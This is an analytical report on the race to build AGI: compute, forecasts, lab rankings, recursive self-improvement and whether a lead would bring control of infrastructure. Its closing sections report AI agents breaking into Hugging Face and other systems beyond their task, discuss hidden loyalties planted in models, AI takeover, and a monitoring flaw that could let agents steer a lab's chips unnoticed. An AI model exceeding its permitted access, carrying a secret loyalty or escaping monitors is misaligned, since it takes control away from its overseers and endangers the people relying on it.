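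Missiles are easier to find than a training run, which weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. A rival might learn too late that a laboratory had succeeded, or attack one that was far from AGI. Private companies could also be targets, since China would have much the same reason to sabotage OpenAI if it thought OpenAI was about to build a superintelligence. But a national project would be a more obvious threat to China, which could hardly dismiss it as an ordinary business.

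A single government project would also have practical drawbacks. Anthropic's recent success came from a narrower research programme than OpenAI's, and a merged laboratory might have missed that approach. The government would have to keep researchers who could earn far more elsewhere. If the project succeeded, one group of officials would gain enormous power.

The United States government has taken some steps toward what Aschenbrenner describes. It owns part of a chipmaker, its national laboratories work with the leading AI companies, and its intelligence chief coordinates AI policy. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But by early December 2026 the government hadn't merged the AI companies, moved their researchers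 to secure sites or taken control of their models.

His date is still possible. A theft of a leading model or a serious attack by AI agents could change opinion in Washington quickly. The government would probably begin with security rules and guaranteed purchases rather than a takeover, since it could get much of what it wanted without running a laboratory.

### The Gulf campuses

The largest planned AI campus in the Gulf is in Abu Dhabi and should eventually have 5 GW of capacity. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building the cluster, and the 2025 plan was for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it.

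Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, wants more than 6 GW of data center capacity by 2034. Its latest project with Nvidia is for 84 MW, or 1.4% of that.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need Washington's permission to fill their data centres with the best chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Nvidia expects its Ohio campus to hold about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, so 35,000 would fill roughly a tenth of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Since November 2026, chips going to the UAE have needed a licence unless everyone involved in the deal is on an approved list. The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies also applies in the Gulf.

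On 20 November, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, because he thought China would take them, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that he had not discussed the idea with his advisers and that only Congress can impose a tax. The threat still makes the Gulf's projects riskier. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts their total value at $153 billion.

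The National suggests such a tax could help local companies by driving away American competitors. That may be true for suppliers of cooling equipment, but a data-centre company in the Gulf would still need Nvidia's chips and a licence to import them.

### Where other countries stand

University of Oxford researchers counted 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European ones, according to GZERO Media. Chinese companies run 30% of these 132 hubs but own only about 5% of the world's AI compute. A small hub counts as much as a huge one, so the count is a better guide to how many sites each country's companies run than to their computing power.

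Europe is far behind by either measure. All its major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

The EU announced in 2025 that it wanted up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It has since proposed a wider package to make more of its own chips, AI models and cloud services. The Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe almost $600 billion over ten years. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

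France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wants countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to share computing and investment. Together they could afford much more computing, but they would still have to buy most of their chips from American companies. Europe's best bargaining tool is ASML's monopoly on EUV machines.

The Carnegie study found that speed matters most in deciding where to build data centres. Its financial model estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much.

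The United States and the UAE ranked highest in the study, mainly because large projects there finish fastest, while Germany ranked last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay is plausible, since American communities have imposed more than 500 moratoriums on data centres. The UAE would fall to fourth if war in the Middle East delayed its projects by 18 months.

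A country that hosts data centres can tax them, cut off their electricity or seize them. But a government that seized American chips could expect Washington to block further shipments, and the seized chips would soon be far behind the newest ones.

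## What forecasts and rankings say about who will be first

Forecasters expect a company to build AGI before any government does. On 26 October 2026, users of Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the first developer would belong to a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would belong to a government project. They are much less sure which company it will be.

### Direct forecasts

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) had Alphabet, Google's parent, well ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. By June 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for second place in the Metaculus forecast. In November 2025, traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, favored OpenAI, which that market combines with Microsoft as one contender.

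| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Manifold | November 2025 | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% | 36% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

In late 2025, The Information found that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets on who would develop AGI first, though traders didn't all agree.

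None of these numbers deserves much trust. By October 2026 the Metaculus question on who will be first had 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question on when AGI will arrive. The question on who will be first can stay open until the end of 2075, so someone who answers it today might wait 49 years to find out whether they were right. Manifold's market settles by 2030 even if no one has built AGI, so a trader can win by naming the company that has made the most progress.

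Who gets there first also depends on how AGI is defined. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, has called Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic might soon be first under a lenient definition, but the race would still be open if AGI had to include physical skill. Even then, Google's advantage in video might not be decisive. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than the other frontier models in the same test, and better than most AI systems built for that purpose.

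Other traders bet on which company will announce AGI, which is easier to settle because a company's claim is enough to decide the bet. In June 2026 they gave a 64% chance that some company would officially claim AGI before 2029 and a 73% chance that one would before 2031, according to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*. If the traders had been thinking mainly about technical progress, the two extra years would probably have added more than nine points.

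Markets on whether a company will claim to have AGI also give the companies similar odds. In May 2026, 11 traders in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI a 14% chance each of claiming AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. xAI may well have been as likely as OpenAI to claim AGI, even though it was probably further from building it.

Forecasts with nearer deadlines haven't done especially well either. In April 2025, OpenAI was the favourite, at 32%, in Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, a market that one person resolves by their own judgement. At the end of the year, FutureSearch thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored five points higher than it on Epoch's index. In late 2025, bettors expected Google to win the 2026 race, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*,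 but Google then went more than seven months without a new flagship model.

### FutureSearch's ranking of five laboratories

In early 2026, FutureSearch published a ranking that forecasts which laboratory will have the best AI at the end of 2026, not which will reach AGI. It ranked each company from 1 (best) to 5 on five inputs. Readers can change these inputs, which makes the ranking more useful than a percentage alone.

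| Laboratory | Models | Data | Compute | Staff | Research automation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it considers staff and research automation more important than the rest. It didn't give exact weights. If those two columns count double, Anthropic's average becomes:

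(1 + 5 + 5 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 7 = 2.14

Google's becomes 2.29 and OpenAI's 2.57. Anthropic passes Google once the two columns count for more than 1.75 times as much as the others.

The argument for giving coding agents extra weight is that better agents speed up research, and faster research produces better agents. A small early lead could then grow until more chips and data couldn't make up for it. FutureSearch thinks this loop will be decisive if coding agents help as much as Anthropic believes. So far the evidence is thin, since even Anthropic hasn't reported a lasting doubling in its rate of progress.

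FutureSearch's compute column looks wrong. It ranked xAI second because of xAI's plans for the Colossus data centres, and OpenAI fourth because OpenAI's deals might not produce working chips. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI was using the most compute in December 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. FutureSearch's ranking was partly based on expected future compute, but xAI's new owner, SpaceX, has since rented much of xAI's computing capacity to Anthropic.

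The models column is doubtful too. FutureSearch called the top three laboratories effectively tied, but a laboratory in that tie could still get a 1 or a 3. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best model at the time scored 154.7, Google's 153.4 and Anthropic's 149.6, which reverses FutureSearch's order. The index may undervalue Claude's strength in long programming tasks, so the reversal doesn't prove FutureSearch wrong. The next table shows how far the averages move when Epoch's order replaces FutureSearch's in one or both columns.

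| Ranks used | Weights | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's | Equal | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.80 |
| FutureSearch's | Staff and automation doubled | 2.29 | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Epoch's for compute | Equal | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Epoch's for compute | Staff and automation doubled | 2.43 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Epoch's for compute and models | Equal | 2.20 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Epoch's for compute and models | Staff and automation doubled | 2.43 | 2.14 | 1.86 |

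Each of the three can come first, and in one of the six versions they tie exactly. Meta and xAI rank behind them in all six. That gap is the most robust result, although Meta has released much better models since FutureSearch ranked it last on quality.

The staff column is also out of date. FutureSearch described a "massive talent exodus" at OpenAI and questioned whether Google's researchers were motivated enough. Moves in 2026, such as Noam Shazeer's to OpenAI and John Jumper's to Anthropic, favour those two companies over Google, though a few prominent moves are weak evidence about the other researchers.

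### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. By the middle of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

This makes the race sound more open than it was, because many of the changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. The table lists the record holders from August 2025 to June 2026, using Epoch AI's published scores.

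| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
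| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | At least 47 |

The leading model changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice. OpenAI led for 283 of the 306 days between the release of GPT-5 and the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By this measure, a company's lead can last much longer than a model's.

Some of these leads were too small to show which model was better. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same day. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's confidence interval for each model is about 11 points wide.

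Another index gave a different leader. On the day Fable 5 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) put it nearly five points ahead of any other laboratory's best model. The indexes disagree partly because Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5 with the standard GPT-5.5, while Epoch had also scored the Pro version, which uses more computing on each answer. Which company leads therefore depends partly on how much computing a model may use per question.

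The lead has kept changing hands since June. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index in the autumn until Fable 5.2 replaced it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so Astra led for just under ten weeks at most. Astra never led the other index, by Artificial Analysis. It ranked second there to Claude Fable 5.1 in September, when Meta was the third-ranked laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index in second place in November, probably behind Fable 5.2.

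Nobody knows the date of AGI, so a forecaster has to guess who will be in front at an unknown moment. A simple model shows how quickly today's ranking loses its value. Suppose that every six months there is a 50% chance of a shake-up, after which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally likely to lead. The chance that today's leader is in front after n half-years is:

1/3 + 2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ

Today's leader has a 50% chance of being in the lead after one year and a 34% chance after four, which is hardly better than picking one of the three at random. If the chance of a shake-up is only 20%, which fits OpenAI's long run on Epoch's index better, those figures rise to 76% and 45%.

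The forecasting model gives the three companies equal chances after every shake-up. This probably understates Google's chances over a long period, since its chips and profits will outlast any one AI model. The forecast also assumes that outsiders can see who leads, which is doubtful because some AI models are unreleased.

### Smaller laboratories and cheaper methods

In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10.5% chance that a developer not on the list of candidates would reach AGI first. Any Chinese winner might have to come from this group or from the two other named candidates, which shared about 8%. The recent record counts against a Chinese winner, since Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States.

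The best-funded small laboratories are hard to judge. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, has said it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so it has no public model to test. According to The Information, Sutskever estimated in late 2025 that it would take 5 to 20 years to develop an AI that could learn new knowledge as well as a person.

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, does release models. Its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, about a third of what the leading models scored that autumn. But it is a small open-weight model designed for efficiency, so the score understates what the company could do with a larger one. France's Mistral also releases open-weight models. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 through an investment that provided money but no AI chips.

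A small laboratory's best hope is a method that needs much less computing. A modest example is Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times to get more calculation out of fewer parameters. But if a start-up with 1% of OpenAI's compute found a method that was ten times as efficient, it would still have only a tenth of OpenAI's effective compute, even if OpenAI kept using its old methods. If OpenAI then adopted the new method, the start-up's share would fall back to 1%.

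To win, the start-up would therefore need a method that is at least a hundred times as efficient, or one that can do something larger versions of current models can't. It would also have to reach AGI before rivals learned of the idea. Ideas are hard to keep secret in this industry because researchers often change employers and rivals learn from published results what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's first reasoning model.

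Forecasters expect some newcomers to join the leaders. Metaculus asked how many new laboratories would, before 2030, become leading ones within two years of being founded. In June 2026, 41 forecasters gave about even odds that there would be at least two. However, a laboratory can count as "leading" without being close to first. For example, if the only requirement were a training run at least one-hundredth the size of the largest, a company could meet it with a model far short of AGI.

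### How the answer changes with the date

Between June and 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. AGI arriving at the start of that range could favour quite different companies from AGI arriving at the end.

If AGI arrives in 2027, its developer will probably train it on chips already installed or ordered, with the staff and methods that laboratories have now. OpenAI's Ohio campus won't be ready by then. Chinese laboratories are about half a year behind and short of chips, so they would need an American pause or an extraordinary discovery to finish first. Meta and SpaceX have the hardware but would have to close the gap in coding within months. OpenAI and Anthropic look strongest on this timetable, because one or the other has led on most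 tests in 2026 and both have gone further than Google in automating research.

Around 2030, money and construction will matter more. Google can pay for several more years of construction from its own profits, while OpenAI needs investors and lenders to keep funding it. By then Anthropic will have received many of the chips it has ordered and will have to pay for them. A company that looked unbeatable in 2026 could have run out of cash or lost a year to a safety failure.

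The present ranking will be of little use by the 2040s. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not exist in 2006, 20 years before Astra. By the 2040s, China may have its own EUV machines, and a government would have had plenty of time to set up a national project. Metaculus forecasters expect a crash programme for AGI, on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects, to begin around February 2028 if one ever does.

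The rough probabilities below come partly from the shake-up model. The 2027 figures are based on OpenAI and Anthropic being equally likely to be today's true leader, with 5% left for everyone else. For 2030, the top three get 25% each and everyone else shares the remaining 25%, which is between Metaculus's 19% and Manifold's 36%. The figures for the 2040s are pure judgement, with a little extra for Google because of its size.

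| First developer | AGI in 2027 | AGI around 2030 | AGI in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Google | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 25% | 65% |

These columns can be combined by giving a quarter of the weight to the first, half to the second and a quarter to the third, roughly in line with the spread of forecasts on Metaculus. For OpenAI, the result is:

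0.25 × 35% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.25 × 10% = 23.75%

OpenAI and Anthropic each get about a 24% chance of being first, Google gets 22.5%, and all other developers together get 30%. The differences between the top three are far smaller than the likely errors in the inputs. Expecting AGI sooner lowers the other developers' chance. If half the weight went to 2027 and only a tenth to the 2040s, their combined chance would fall to 19%, while OpenAI and Anthropic would rise to about 28.5% each.

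## Whether reaching AGI first would bring control of infrastructure

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Some researchers argue that whichever company built AGI first could soon control far more. The argument has four steps:

1. The leader uses its AGI to do AI research, which speeds up.
2. Its lead over rivals grows, because they are still working at the old speed.
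3. It turns the lead into money, hacking ability or political power.
4. With these, it decides who may use chips, data centres and cloud services.

If any step fails, the company has an excellent product but not much more control over infrastructure than it had before.

### Bostrom and AI 2027

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A company with that lead would also control the world's chips, but a company could corner the chip supply with far less power.

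Bostrom thought that whether one project would pull ahead of the others depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took hours or days, one project would probably complete the transition before any rival began it. If it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. He thought either was possible if it took months or years, the range most people now argue about. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of development into years or months.

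*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company automates its research until its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as before. In one ending, the AI takes power. In the other, the US president uses the Defense Production Act to take computing from OpenBrain's American rivals, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Even in this scenario, the company needs government intervention as well as its technology to get the extra chips.

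### How a two-month lead could grow

Suppose the leader automates its research T months before its nearest rival, and its research then runs s times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has moved ahead by:

s × T months of ordinary progress

A two-month lead becomes four months of progress if research runs twice as fast (the slow scenario below) and 20 months if it runs ten times as fast (the fast scenario). Twenty months is longer than the 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A Chinese laboratory six months behind the leader would trail by one year of progress in the slow scenario and five years in the fast one.

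If the rival then automates its own research just as well, it stays two months behind, but the leader makes much more progress in two months than before.

Research would probably take time to reach ten times its old speed. In September 2026, 22 researchers published an estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report. If the speed rose by the same proportion every month, the leader would be only about 2.3 months of ordinary progress ahead when a rival two months behind reached full automation. Eighteen months after the leader's own full automation, its lead would be almost 18 months of ordinary progress. The lead could still become enormous, but rivals and governments would have more than a year to respond if they knew what was happening.

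### What would shrink the lead

Distillation could help the rival catch up. The Institute for Progress estimated that it cuts American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones by about half. If it did the same here, the lead would shrink from 20 months to 10. Rivals can only distill a model they can use, so the leader could protect its lead by keeping its AGI for internal research. That would cost it most of the revenue it would need to buy more chips.

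A rival laboratory could match the leader's model overnight by stealing its parameters, because a copy works as well as the original. But it would still need chips to run the model, and with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, it could run only about a sixteenth as many AI researchers.

People also carry methods between companies. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left to lead work at OpenAI on AI that improves itself. Such moves may matter less once AI does most of the research, because fewer people will know how the newest methods work.

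The rival's own coding agents would help it too. If they made its research 1.5 times as fast, the rival would cover two months of ordinary progress in 1.33 months, and the leader's gain in the fast scenario would fall from 20 months to about 13.

A shortage of compute would limit the speed-up itself. Suppose researchers spend a share w of their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI does everything else k times as fast. Research then speeds up by:

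1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of research time and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, research runs only 4.8 times as fast, so a two-month lead is worth less than 10 months of research at the original speed. If waiting takes up 50%, research runs less than twice as fast. AI could reduce the waiting by designing smaller or better experiments, but one estimate is that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so researchers would still have many experiments to wait for.

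### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. They asked when progress would keep accelerating even if a laboratory added no staff or chips. In their model, this happens when:

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

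The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. The economists set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The research gain is how much more productive research becomes when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models and implies that raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself only if each point made research about 15% more productive.

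The economists estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9%. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models gained 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

Both inputs are rough. The staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the economists think the staff overestimated their productivity gain. If Claude only doubled their productivity, the gain per point would be 4.4%.

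The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. With that figure, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

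In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the 22 researchers (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, while full automation could add the equivalent of millions, because a company can run many copies of the same model. They note that some experts expect full automation within a few years. 董 reports that they estimate the return to research at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI. In the economists' formula, those values would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%.

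Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all the research, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. Chan and colleagues also admit that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

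Some of the 22 work for companies that would gain from faster AI research, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, though they signed in a personal capacity and want governments to supervise their employers. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives at least a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Other forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025, though they were predicting a different measure. Experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029.

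Experiments suggest that current AI agents still struggle to find improvements where people have already looked hard. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made 82 improvements and cut the training time 33-fold. Each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, so $10,000 of human work should buy about 4%. The AI models had budgets of up to $10,000 and made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty of METR, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and cites several experts who think AI has so far found only the easiest improvements.

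Agents may also speed up research for a while before the gains stall. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by just under half, and further work on the first part would barely lower it.

### Buying, hacking or commanding the machines

Even a company with a large lead would have to use it to gain control of chips, and the most ordinary way would be to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which higher output pays for more research. For one company, a better model brings in revenue, which the company spends on chips to help make the next model.

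This loop can only run as fast as suppliers deliver chips. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a company that bought every new chip would own 38% of the stock after six months and 62% after a year. In practice it couldn't buy them all, because other customers have already ordered many of them and spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. An AGI might design a much better chip, but TSMC would still need months to make it. Google could gain control faster than OpenAI or Anthropic because it would start with a quarter of the stock.

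Hacking would be a faster way to gain control of infrastructure, but it would work better for sabotage than for lasting control. An AGI that was very good at hacking could ruin rivals' training runs and so protect its developer's lead. Using their chips for months would be harder, because the owners would notice the missing capacity and could disconnect the machines. A company that attacked other companies' data centres would be committing a serious crime, and a foreign government might treat the attack as an act of war.

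Political power could bring control of infrastructure without either buying or hacking it. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that people who seize power usually need many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might no longer need them. The report describes three dangers:

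- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model that armies and ministries then adopt.
- A few people could have exclusive access to much better AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The first danger is greatest with a head of state, who already commands the police and the army. A company would probably need the second, a hidden loyalty, or the third, exclusive access. A hidden loyalty would have to survive testing by the armed forces, and the company would have to wait until they relied on the model. Exclusive access might last only until a rival with a similar model helped the government defend itself.

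Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens and the branches of government the ability to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. This would work best before anyone has a large lead, because a government can't give its courts or parliament a model that only one company has.

The leading AI company might not need a coup to get most of the chips. A government afraid of a foreign rival could legally give it other companies' computing, as in *AI 2027*. But the government could later decide to give the chips to someone else.

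### The owners, governments and rivals in its way

OpenAI or Anthropic would still be using someone else's chips after reaching AGI, and a cloud company can suspend a customer within hours. Better algorithms might make a laboratory more dependent on its cloud provider. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that the largest past algorithmic improvements worked best with large amounts of training compute. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms stop helping once compute stops growing, so the leader would need more chips to benefit from its own discoveries.

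In the slow scenario, owners would have months to notice the leader's progress and demand higher rents or a share of the company. In the fast one, they might not notice in time, especially if the company used its AGI only for internal research. They might also prefer not to intervene. Microsoft and Amazon own shares in the laboratories they supply, and their shares in a laboratory would be worth far more if it had AGI. The owners' power is no obstacle to Google, which owns the chips its laboratory uses.

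Governments can stop a company when the owners won't, but they often need time to decide how. The US government's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its first report. In that time, the leader would make about eight months of ordinary progress in the slow scenario and more than three years in the fast one. But a frightened government can act much faster than a committee, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity without understanding AI in detail. *The US's superintelligence strategy* (Clark) describes a paper in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the next stage will go. That advice makes most sense for the fast scenario, in which there may be no time to create new options later.

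Rivals have usually caught up with the leader within weeks or months. If they still do in the slow scenario, the leader would have a better product for a while, but customers would still have alternatives. In the fast scenario, the leader would be the only developer with automated research for about two months, and would then have a large advantage over a rival that was also speeding up.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gives some reason to doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough to gain control of infrastructure. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, and didn't use them to take control of the world. The comparison is limited because the United States had few bombs at first and its leaders didn't try to take control. AI might also give its owner power over many more things than a bomb does.

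### How fast AI spreads through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a powerful invention changes the world only as fast as people can put it to use. Companies first have to build products with it, then customers have to adopt them and reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electric motors at first because owners used them to replace steam engines in the same buildings. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable AI can't control a bank or a power grid unless it gets access to them.

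Their argument is strongest against the idea that AGI would quickly make money for its developer. But AI has already spread faster than electric motors did, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Slow adoption also matters less for research and hacking, since the leader could use its AGI for both without needing customers. In the fast scenario, the leader could improve its models for months before most businesses had finished adopting the previous ones.

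Cunningham and colleagues offer a different reason why the leader's power might grow slowly. AI could improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, but much less at messy work such as running a factory or negotiating with a regulator. Faster AI research would then have a limited effect on the economy. A company with that kind of AI might excel at hacking and mathematics but still struggle to build a data centre on time.

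The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were the best at spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States did more to spread machine tools across industries, helped by a broad supply of trained engineers. If AI follows the same pattern, China could gain more from adopting AI widely than the United States would from building AGI first.

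Ding's cases unfolded over decades, so they fit the slow scenario much better. None of the technologies he studied could do the research needed to improve itself. His theory is also about national economic power, which a country can gain without controlling who else may use chips. It still gives good reason to doubt that an American laboratory reaching AGI first would settle the competition between the two countries.

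### If the AI takes control instead

The argument so far depends on the developer controlling its AGI. Otherwise, the developer could reach AGI first without gaining any power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might make humans more likely to lose control. Pachocki's warning about unsolved alignment and monitoring matters most in the fast scenario, in which people would have three days to check changes that used to take a month.

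In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Like the breaches by Claude models, the break-in shows that agents given a narrow task can get into systems their developers did not intend them to access, and that the barriers around a test can fail.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't show that the agents wanted power, that they could have held on to another company's machines once the owner tried to remove the agents, or that they could have kept running without OpenAI's chips. Taking over a data centre permanently would require all three, as well as electricity, repairs and people who either didn't notice or chose to help.

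An AI might gain control of its developer's chips without breaking into anything. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If staff also let AI agents schedule the experiments and check each other's work, the agents would effectively decide how the company used its chips. People could still switch the machines off, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and a flaw like the one reviewers found in OpenAI's monitoring could prevent that.
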